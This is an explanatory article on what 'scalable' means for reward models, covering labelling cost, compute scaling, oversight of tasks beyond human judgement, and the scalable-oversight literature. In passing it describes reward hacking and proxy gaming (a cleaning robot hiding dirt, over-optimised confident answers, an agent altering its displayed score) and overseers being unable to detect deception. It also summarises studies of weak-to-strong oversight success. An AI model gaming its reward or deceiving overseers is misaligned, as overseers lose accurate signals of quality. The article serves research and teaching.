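# What "scalable" means for a reward model: labelling cost, compute, and tasks beyond human judgement

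## What a reward model is and what a claim that it scales says

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's output by estimating how good a human judge would find it. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots, coding agents and other systems on tasks where nobody can write a formula for success. People can usually recognise a good summary or a sound change to a program, but they cannot grade millions of them during training. The reward model learns from a much smaller number of human judgements and then does that grading.

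Researchers often call a reward model, or a way of building one, "scalable". They may mean that it needs little human labelling, that it improves with more computing power, or that it stays accurate on tasks too hard for people to judge. A reward model can have one of these properties without the others.

### From pairs of outputs to a score

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that later actions earn more. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems without access to such a score in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than people can practically grade directly, so they trained a second network to predict human judgements and used its predictions as the reward. Contractors watched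 pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to pick the better one. Their feedback covered less than 1% of what the system did.

Reward modelling relies on an assumption that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states explicitly: for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one. Where the assumption fails, people can no longer supply trustworthy judgements.

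*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe for building a reward model for language models. A model produces two written answers to the same prompt. A judge picks one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Developers then add a small final layer to a language model so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer together. Training adjusts the model's parameters until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.

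The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links the numbers to the choices. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If a reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0, the gap is 1.0, and the model's predicted probability that a judge would pick A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the judge's actual choice. It is about 0.31 (−log 0.73) if the judge picks A and about 1.31 (−log 0.27) if the judge picks B. The gradient on the two scores is proportional to the probability the model gives to the rejected answer, so it is about 2.7 times as large when the judge picks B, the less expected answer.

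The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. A Bradley-Terry score therefore ranks answers to the same prompt but has no built-in pass mark. A ranking is enough to pick the best of several candidates for one task, but a score used as a measurement has to mean the same thing across tasks and models. This distinction is central to *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), which scores code changes against a written checklist.

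The formula also assumes that judges' error rate falls toward zero as the gap widens, but people make mistakes on easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random, which would lower the 0.73 above to about 0.71.

### Training against the score

The policy is the model that developers train against the reward model's scores. The simplest way to use those scores is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes them to make high-scoring answers more likely.

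Both methods move the answers away from what the original policy would have produced. Researchers usually measure the distance by KL divergence, which is how much more probable the new answers are under the new policy than under the old one, on average and on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates it as log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers sampled. Picking the best of 16 answers gives a divergence of about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9.

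In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a hard limit instead, selecting the policy with the highest expected score among those whose divergence from the starting policy is at most K, the divergence budget. Budgets do not transfer well between methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n to get a comparable effect.

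Optimisation against a reward model has to be limited because the reward model is only a stand-in for true quality. Over-optimisation begins when a policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse at the same task on fresh examples. An over-optimised policy really has become better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. A common symptom is long, confident answers that score well without being helpful. How much optimisation a reward model can support depends on its size and its labels, and has to be measured empirically.

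Detecting over-optimisation requires measuring true quality, and collecting enough human labels to do that is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a gold evaluator, a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then optimise a policy against one of these smaller models and use the gold evaluator to track "true" quality. Aouad and colleagues use the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

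The design makes measurement cheap and consistent. Within the experiment, however, the gold evaluator is right by definition about every answer. The experiment can show how well a small model recovers a judge's preferences, but as it stands, it cannot represent a task on which the judge is consistently wrong.

### A reward model for code changes

A company might use coding agents to propose changes to its software and have its engineers review them. The engineers compare pairs of proposed changes that address the same issue, and the company trains a reward model on their choices. It then uses the model's scores to rank new proposals and to train the agents.

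Two 2025 papers describe real scorers of this general sort. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues) presents one that takes the full record of an agent's work on an issue and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether the agent resolved it. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues) presents one that takes several candidate changes together and writes out its reasoning before naming the correct ones. Both scorers learned from the pass or fail results of software tests rather than reviewers' preferences, so the imaginary company's scorer is closer to the standard recipe.

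*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a firm where AI came to write about 90% of proposed changes. The volume of changes grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The firm kept pace by letting work bypass human review rather than by reviewing faster.

A company in that position could ask how many reviewer hours its reward model needs, whether a larger one scores better, and whether it is right about changes that no reviewer can assess.

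### The form of a scalability claim

A claim that a reward model scales must specify what grows, what stays within a bound as it grows, and what quality holds. If nothing grows, there is nothing to claim, and if nothing stays bounded, almost any method scales for a company willing to pay enough. People most easily leave out the quality, but the claim is worthless without it, because a coin toss can score any number of code changes with no labels.

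The three senses of "scalable" fill the blanks like this:

| Sense | What grows | What stays bounded | What quality must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-cost scaling | The volume of the policy's output | Human labour spent on labels, which may grow, but much more slowly than the output | The reward model's agreement with the judgements people would have given |
| Compute scaling | Model size, training compute, or computation per judgement | The stock of labels and the range of tasks | Reward quality, which must rise, and along a curve that smaller runs predict |
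| Difficulty scaling | The difficulty of the tasks, past the point where people can reliably judge the results unaided | The unaided ability of the people supervising | The correctness of the reward |

Under compute scaling, the labels and tasks must stay fixed because otherwise nobody could tell what caused an improvement. When Gao and colleagues varied the size of their reward models, they kept the training data at 90,000 comparisons and the policy at 1.2 billion parameters. The curve must also be predictable, because a developer deciding whether to pay for a larger reward model needs a forecast and can't get it from a single lucky large run.

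For difficulty scaling, a reward model's quality has to mean correctness. Agreement with reviewers is an adequate measure for ordinary changes, which reviewers can mostly assess. When reviewers cannot assess a change, their verdicts are partly guesswork, so a high rate of agreement with them does not show that the reward model is correct.

Even when everyone accepts the reviewers' verdicts, a scorer can be good for one use and bad for another. Shum and colleagues compared two scorers that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts at a coding task, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When they used each as the reward in reinforcement learning, one supported steady improvement, but with the other, training became unstable and collapsed. The scorer that failed was worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones across the whole range, and its scores were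 a poorer guide to the actual chance of success. These weaknesses matter more in training, which uses the scores of all the attempts, than in picking the best attempt, which only requires the top of the ranking to be right. A claim that a reward model's quality holds should therefore state what the model is used for as well as how quality is measured.

### One reward model, three answers

Back to the company, with some invented numbers. Its reviewers label 5,000 pairs of changes at three minutes a pair, which comes to 250 hours. Over the following year the agents go from 1,000 proposals a week to 100,000. Spot checks show that the reward model still agrees with reviewers 85% of the time, and the company has bought no further labels. Label-cost scaling holds over that range. (It might not hold over the next one, if the agents start writing code unlike anything in the original 5,000 pairs.)

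Now suppose the reviewers all tend to miss bugs that appear only when two processes write to the same record at once, and prefer whichever change looks tidier. Their labels then favour tidy code that contains such a bug. A reward model that predicted these reviewers perfectly would repeat all their mistakes, on any number of changes, with no extra labelling. It would do very well on the first question but badly on the third.

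A larger model may not help. Suppose the company trains a model ten times the size on the same labels, and its agreement with reviewers rises to 90%, as the trend from smaller models predicted. The reward model has then scaled with compute on the company's chosen measure, but some of the gain may come from reproducing the reviewers' blind spot more accurately. A larger language model may instead have learned enough about simultaneous writes from its earlier training to give the buggy change a lower score despite the labels. Its agreement with reviewers would then fall on those changes, and the company's measure would count the improvement as an error.

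A reward model can also do well on the third question, about tasks beyond human judgement, and very badly on the first, about labelling cost. Three engineers could spend two working days on each pair, using profilers, simulated traffic and purpose-built tests, and produce sound labels for changes that no reviewer could assess by reading. At 48 hours a pair, 5,000 pairs would take 240,000 hours. A reward model may also need little labelling but gain nothing from size, if a small one already fits the labels about as well as their noise allows.

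The number of hours depends on whose work is counted. The scorer that Xu and colleagues built learns from test results, so it needs no reviewer to compare anything, but somebody has to set up an environment in which the tests can run. Xu and colleagues cite a figure of about seven human minutes per issue for this, even with a language model's help. They labelled 14,628 candidate changes from 2,438 issues, so at that rate the setup would take about 284 hours, or a little over a minute per label. This estimate leaves out the time that developers spent writing the tests. Xu and colleagues say that their scorer does not replace high-quality tests, because its training relies on changes that such tests have checked.

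Some real software changes are too large for any reviewer to assess. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun, a large toolkit for JavaScript programs, to Rust. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work (Anthropic owns Bun and employs him). A reviewer who compared two complete rewrites of that size would probably produce a label of little value. According to Willison (2026), the project was workable because Bun's existing tests were in TypeScript, so they could be used to check whether the new version conformed to the old, and agents could automate much of the initial port. The tests do not measure how easily engineers will be able to maintain the new code, or what the program does in cases they leave out. A reward model for changes of this size would also have to assess both correctly.

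## How the word scalable came to cover three things

Label-cost scaling and difficulty scaling both come from scalable oversight, a problem that AI safety researchers have defined in at least two ways since 2016. Compute scaling comes from separate work on how machine learning improves with more computing power.

### Oversight on a budget

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed scalable oversight among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. It sorted the problems by what goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or the objective may be right but the system learns badly or explores dangerously. Scalable oversight covers a case in between, where the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, such as asking a person, but evaluating it often is too expensive. The system then has to extrapolate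 from a few evaluations and may extrapolate wrongly.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy when they see the office or whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained only on whether dirt is visible could sweep it under the rug. Amodei and colleagues wanted to get more out of a limited "oversight budget" by combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect stand-in.

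Under this definition, careful inspection gives the right answer and its only drawback is its cost, which is the problem that label-cost scaling addresses.

### Learning from a few rewards

Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one way to frame the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward throughout. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but researchers still judge it on all of them. The rewards it sees may be a random sample, or the agent may choose which ones to ask for. An agent that chooses should limit both its requests and its training time.

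The baseline is to ignore the unscored attempts and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. This is slow because, if one attempt in ten has a reward, the agent needs about ten times as many attempts to see the same number of rewards. The aim is to use the unscored attempts too, so that the agent learns almost as quickly and robustly as if every attempt had a score.

To do this, the agent has to find signals that predict the reward but are easier to get, and learn when to trust them. The cleaning robot might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of a detailed evaluation, and later that a check for visible dirt is even easier and still useful. Amodei and colleagues suggest that such a robot would have a reason not to hide a mess under the rug. If it did, the user's reaction would no longer predict the real reward, and the robot needs that prediction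 to learn from the easier signals. The argument only works if the occasional detailed evaluation includes a look under the rug.

The most direct method Amodei and colleagues list is to train a model that predicts the reward and use its predictions on the unscored attempts, with less weight where those predictions are uncertain. The agent then learns from a reward model. Other methods let the agent ask about events that look important, or use the unscored attempts to learn how the environment behaves. They also mention two approaches outside this framework. People could give rough hints or overall statistics about a system's decisions, or a top-level agent could learn from rare rewards while setting more frequent ones for the sub-agents that do the work.

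"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed starting with very simple tests, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart with the reward given on a random 10% of attempts. Next would come Atari games, where an agent could learn from a small number of direct rewards and otherwise read its score off the screen. In a harder variant, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one. If learning needed little enough data, people could then supply the rewards themselves, perhaps for robot locomotion. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on both this paper and the 2017 experiments with video clips, which covered simulated robots and Atari games.

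### Scalable and economical as separate requirements

In his slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) listed efficiency and durability as separate goals. He wanted every working AI design to have an aligned counterpart, roughly a version that does what people want. The counterpart should be "nearly as efficient" as the original, and both conditions should still hold as the underlying techniques improve.

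Leike and colleagues made a similar distinction in their 2018 paper on reward modelling, which sets three requirements for any method of getting agents to behave as their users intend. "Scalable" means the method keeps working in the long term and can "scale to agents with superhuman performance". They call any method that fails this requirement a stopgap. "Economical" means training aligned agents carries no penalty in cost or performance compared with other training methods. A penalty would give developers a reason to build unaligned agents. "Pragmatic" means aiming for a minimum workable solution instead of an answer to every safety problem.

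In this scheme, savings on labels fall under "economical". Leike and colleagues list features that could make reward modelling economical, the first being that users need not give feedback on every interaction. But a reward model that needs very few labels could still fail to be economical if it slows down training or produces a weaker agent.

Leike and colleagues return to labels in their list of challenges. Under the heading "amount of feedback", they ask whether people can produce enough labels for an accurate reward model "within a realistic budget", and they think the answer depends on how well the model generalises. An agent that has learned to do many real-world tasks may already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation, and pointing to a concept it has should take fewer labels than teaching it a new one. But machine learning systems can fail on inputs that no person would find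 confusing, which suggests that they don't generalise the way humans do. If so, even a large number of labels may not be enough.

Leike and colleagues separately discuss tasks that people cannot evaluate, such as writing programs in raw machine code or introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects take time to appear. For these tasks, they propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate the next agent. A reader could therefore accept all the paper's claims about saving labels and still doubt that reward modelling will work for superhuman agents.

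### From limited time to limited ability

*Scalable AI control*, an undated Arbital essay from Christiano's blog that shares its title with his slides, describes a supervisor who lacks ability rather than time. In its example, a user presses a button to reward a learning system whenever it completes a task. If the system is a world-class party planner and the user is not, the system will learn to produce plans that look good to the user, which may not be the best plans, and pressing the button more often would not help. The essay counts this technique as not scalable because it works less well as the system improves.

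Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) discuss both problems in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They describe semi-supervised learning as a first step towards scalable oversight, because an expert only has to give feedback occasionally. For artificial general intelligence, however, they see scalable oversight as a question of safety instead of "data efficiency or human effort", because at some point people will be unable to tell whether the system is acting in their interest or deceiving them. They phrase the goal from the system's point of view: "If the designers understood what I was doing, they would approve of it."

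The cleaning robot's objective also depended on a hypothetical judgement, which was what the user would think after a few hours of inspection. Someone could actually spend those hours, but the designers of a very capable system may not be able to understand what it is doing, however long they spend.

By 2022, scalable oversight had come to be defined by supervisors' limited ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it, without mentioning cost, as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task requires. The supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to stay reliable when the model has information that its supervisors lack or is deliberately misleading them.

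It also differs slightly from difficulty scaling, which concerns whether the supervisor can judge the result, because it compares the abilities of the system and the supervisor. A supervisor who is less able than the system usually can't judge its results either, but chess is an exception. Chess programs outplay every human, yet anyone who knows the rules can see who won, so a reward for winning stays correct however strong the program becomes.

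Later definitions mostly keep the emphasis on ability but often bring cost back in as a motive. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, traces scalable oversight to two challenges: the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what AI systems do. But it states the goal as keeping AI systems aligned with human intent even when they surpass human expertise, which reflects only the second challenge. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure safety progress, defines scalable oversight in terms of superhuman systems whose actions human evaluators do not fully understand. A caption in the same section describes benchmarks for situations where human supervision is "limited or impractical", which could equally mean a shortage of time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) begins by noting that AI computations are too fast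 and complex to inspect exhaustively, then turns to the problem of supervising tasks too complex for people to verify directly.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give the 2016 and 2022 definitions one after the other. They think volume is the more immediate problem, because the amount of AI-written code and research threatens to overwhelm human oversight "long before" its content exceeds what experts can understand. They say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning only supplies a reward for attempts that nobody has inspected, and people learn nothing more about those attempts, so it isn't a counterexample. Bodkin and colleagues want the people responsible for AI-written research to explain it to an auditor without AI help, and a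 reward model can't give them the understanding they would need to do that.

### One problem or two?

One could argue that the 2016 definition covered both problems from the start, if a hard task is one where a sound judgement takes a lot of work. The few hours of inspection in the cleaning example could become a few months, or the work of a whole team. Leike and colleagues similarly say that evaluation can be "easier" than producing the behaviour in terms of labour, effort or the number of insights required. One of Bowman and colleagues' two tasks was hard because participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Amodei and colleagues themselves note, in discussing safe exploration, that an agent may act too often for people to check or too fast for them to judge.

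This seems right for tasks where more time leads to better judgements. The imaginary software company from the previous section spent 250 hours on 5,000 quick comparisons, while a sound judgement of a difficult pair took 48 hours of engineers' time. The same 250 hours could have produced five sound judgements and 200 quick ones. Amodei and colleagues had this kind of mixture in mind, with a few true evaluations and many quick stand-ins.

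Five sound judgements are very few to check the quick ones against. If quick verdicts on difficult pairs were right only 55% of the time, they would match all five sound ones about once in twenty tries (0.55 to the fifth power is 0.05). The company's budget problem is severe, but more money would solve it.

Now suppose the bug depends on something none of the engineers understands, so they are as likely to be wrong after two days as after three minutes. The company can't buy a true evaluation at any price. A semi-supervised learner then has nothing to check its cheap signals against, and a larger budget only buys more labels with the same mistake. The 2016 definition doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the designer has some way to evaluate the objective.

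The distinction affects which remedies can work. Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, an article for general readers, asks how people will control machines they cannot understand or evaluate, and then introduces Christiano's work on semi-supervised learning. That work can help when people can evaluate a machine slowly. If they cannot evaluate it at all, they need another way to get a correct judgement.

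A developer can partly test whether reviewers lack time by giving them ten times as long on a sample of cases. If their verdicts change and later evidence supports the new ones, lack of time was at least part of the problem. If the verdicts stay the same, the result is ambiguous, since the reviewers may have been right the first time or may have missed the same thing twice.

### More computing power

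Elsewhere in machine learning, a method that scales is usually one that improves with more computing power. The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a particular domain, citing chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computation grows. Developers of reward models can similarly train a larger model or use more computation for each judgement.

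Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues put numbers on this kind of improvement in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured a language model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next. Where neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant they fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which cuts it by about 16%. A curve fitted to small models can therefore forecast the loss of a large one. The requirement that compute scaling bring predictable improvement comes from this work, and Gao and colleagues used the same vocabulary for reward models in 2022.

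These results didn't depend on anyone judging difficult work, because the rules of chess determine who won and the next word of an existing text is already on the page. The labels for a reward model, however, are people's judgements, which may be wrong.

Research on oversight gives computing power a different role. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano asks "Scaling to handle what?" and lists faster computers among the foreseeable kinds of progress that a control technique should withstand. More computation here improves the system that the method has to control, whereas for Sutton it improves the method itself. Both can happen at once with a reward model, because a developer with more computing power can enlarge the reward model and the policy together.

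The two vocabularies already appear together in the 2018 paper on reward modelling. Leike and colleagues also write there about scaling reinforcement learning across many machines and about "scalable function approximators" such as deep neural networks, and neither phrase concerns superhuman agents.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) deliberately combines these senses of the word. It defines scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, then examines how well that process scales. The paper models oversight as a game in which each side has an Elo rating, as in chess. A system's rating rises with its general capability, except at the low end, where the system is too weak to play the game, and at the high end, where further capability no longer helps. The paper uses the resulting curves to predict how likely oversight is to succeed, given the capabilities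 of the two sides. In four test games with a gap of 400 points in general capability, a chain of overseers, each supervising a stronger one, succeeded between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time. Success rates were lower against stronger systems.

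## Human labelling cost and the returns to more labels

A claim that a reward model needs few labels can mean three things. It can mean that people make few comparisons for each policy output the model scores, that it takes few extra comparisons to improve the model's accuracy by a given amount, or that each comparison takes a qualified person little time.

If the imaginary software company's agents write 100,000 changes a week for a year, its 5,000 labels come to about one per 1,000 changes. That ratio keeps falling as the agents write more, even if the reward model never improves. It can't be used to predict whether raising the model's agreement with reviewers from 85% to 90% would take another 5,000 labels or another 500,000. It also doesn't account for the time each label takes, which could be three minutes or 48 hours. A method that halves the number of labels but triples the time each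 one takes would raise the company's labour bill by half.

### Spreading a few labels over many actions

A reward model reduces the number of human labels needed per output because each comparison adjusts a model that then scores everything the policy does. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected clip comparisons and trained the reward model at the same time. One judgement about a stumbling robot could therefore change the reward for many later movements that nobody watched.

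On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, an agent trained on 5,500 human comparisons matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also used comparisons to teach behaviours that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In a racing game, an agent learned to keep level with other cars from 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play.

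Estimates of how much human work a method needs can differ quite a lot depending on whether you count labels or hours. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips, whereas earlier researchers had used whole runs. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as the earlier researchers but used less than 10 times as much human time. They also found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, so they looked for a length that made good use of the labeller's time.

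*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* estimates that an Atari game required about $36 of labour (five hours at the US minimum wage) and about $25 of computing. It concludes that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns, but this depends on the labels being cheap. If each comparison took 48 hours of engineers' time, labour would cost far more than computing and saving labels would matter a great deal.

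Labelling also had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally went on indefinitely. They usually reduced the labelling rate in inverse proportion to the agent's experience, so the rate halved when the experience doubled. Each doubling of experience then needs about the same number of new labels, and the total grows with the logarithm of the policy's output, which is slow enough for label-cost scaling as long as the reward model stays accurate.

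### The most that M comparisons can buy

How much better does a policy get when its reward model has more labels? Aouad and colleagues derived an upper limit in September 2026:

Δ ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The result applies to a simplified world with a large stock of possible answers, each with a fixed true reward. The symbols mean:

- Δ is the average gain in true reward over the starting policy, which chooses without any information about rewards.
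- σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, which follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution.
- M is the number of comparisons in the training data.
- p is the probability that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. It stands for how well labels from one prompt carry over to another.
- K is the divergence budget in nats, and log is the natural logarithm.

The proof sets one limit from the labels and another from the divergence budget, and the smaller one applies. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those earns only the average reward. About 2pM of the labelled answers, at most, will be relevant to a new prompt, and the policy can't do better than pick the best of them. The expected best of m draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, because very high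 values are so rare. (The extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average answer.)

The divergence budget similarly limits selection. Roughly, a policy that stays within K nats of its starting point can be no more selective than someone picking the best of e^K answers. This gives a limit of σ√(2K), which agrees with the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues had already measured.

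The first half of the proof does not depend on what a label records, so the limit would be the same even if every comparison revealed the exact reward of both answers. Better labels can bring a policy closer to the limit, but only labels on new answers, or labels that carry over to more prompts, can raise it.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the limit by having labellers compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which ranks the whole set. With large budgets, the gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The same holds for large budgets when label noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

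### What 100 times the labels would add

Suppose p is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, 2pM is 200 and the limit is σ√(2 log 201), or about 3.26σ. With 1,000,000 comparisons, 2pM is 20,000 and the limit is about 4.45σ. Collecting 100 times as many labels therefore raises the limit by about 37%. At three minutes a comparison, labelling time would rise from 500 hours to 50,000. Doubling the 3.26σ limit would take about 82 billion comparisons.

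These figures assume that K is large enough not to matter. The table gives the limits, in units of σ, when it does:

| Comparisons | K not binding | K = 7 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| 100,000 | 3.90 | 3.74 | 3.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.45 | 3.74 | 3.16 |

In best-of-n sampling, a budget of K = 5 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 400 answers. At that budget, labels beyond the first 10,000 add nothing. At K = 7, or the best of about 3,000 answers, labels stop helping at around 55,000. Making full use of a million comparisons would take K = 9.9, or the best of about 54,000 answers. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes labels, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

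Because p and M appear only as a product, making labels carry over to ten times as many prompts has the same effect on the limit as buying ten times as many labels. A reward model that generalises better could therefore save a lot of labelling, but it would raise the best achievable reward only modestly because the dependence is logarithmic.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with their gold evaluator and reward models of three sizes. They increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and had each reward model pick the best of n answers, for many values of n. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n.

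With noise-free labels and the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) had an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.803 for growth proportional to √M and 0.571 for growth proportional to M. Across all three model sizes, the √(log M) curve had an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 on noise-free labels. Drawing labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula changed 33.6% of them and lowered the R² to about 0.95 or 0.96.

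This is good evidence of steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root. A plain log M curve scored 0.990, compared with 0.992 for the predicted square-root curve, and did slightly better for the smallest reward model when labels were noisy. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger models trained on noise-free labels. The choice hardly matters for budgeting because both curves flatten quickly. The researchers also fitted each curve's starting height and slope to the results, so the experiment supports the shape of the law but not the 37% in the example. That figure also goes beyond the largest dataset they tested.

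The theory also leaves out some features of real training. Gold scores for the four prompts the researchers examined closely were not normally distributed, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones in all four cases. The experiment selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy without training one.

The judge was a gold evaluator, a model whose scores counted as the truth. The law describes the returns to learning a judge's preferences, but neither it nor the experiment covers tasks the judge gets wrong.

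### Choosing which pairs to label

The law also assumes that developers choose pairs without using earlier labels. Active selection uses those labels to choose what to ask next. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017 by training three reward models and asking people about the clips on which the models' predictions varied most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing at random.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make the largest recent claim in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, that they matched the results of 200,000 ordinary labels with fewer than 20,000. For each prompt, their 9-billion-parameter policy writes 16 answers. A reward model with 100 small add-on networks estimates how likely the judge is to prefer each answer to each of the others, and the judge sees the pair for which the networks' estimates differ most. For example, when asked for the sentiment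 of a comment about drinking water, the policy might produce "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Comparing those two would give the reward model almost no information, so the system would instead choose "positive" and "Neutral".

Selection accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels. The ordinary method collected all its labels on answers from the starting policy, while the new one updated the policy and reward model after every 64 comparisons. Asghari and colleagues also changed the training rule to stop the policy's performance from collapsing partway through training. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels, so nobody has shown the same reduction with human labellers. They also project that a million labels under the new method would match a billion under the ordinary one, but they got this figure by extending two fitted curves well past their 200,000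 training prompts.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for active selection with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. For policies of up to 7 billion parameters, active selection had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each round of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. That delay might be acceptable if each label took an engineer two days, but only if selection reduced the number of labels needed. The clearest benefit of active selection was preventing collapses in general ability in the weakest model. Oh and colleagues tried only one selection method, and they suggest that a modern policy's own answers are already varied enough for random pairs to work well.

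Methods that reduce the labels needed to train a policy may not save as many when training a reward model. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways of choosing pairs from the answers of 30 language models, with another language model as judge. Policies trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the paper's two new methods did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third.

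Melikidze and colleagues' two methods look for pairs with a large expected difference in quality. On RewardBench 2, a fixed test for reward models, the better of the two improved the score by 0.339, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. Choosing the most uncertain pairs improved it by 0.297, but they treat differences within 0.02 as noise, so this was no clear gain over random pairs. Another method achieved 0.318 but required the judge to score all 30 answers to every prompt to find the best and worst. For 60,000 pairs, that means 1.8 million judgements instead of 120,000, a difference that doesn't show up in the number of finished pairs.

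*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, asking about pairs whose rewards are almost equal, and supports this with a mathematical guarantee on the number of labels needed. The Bradley-Terry formula partly supports this approach. If P is the probability that the judge prefers answer A, a label's information about the score gap is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.10 when they differ by 2.

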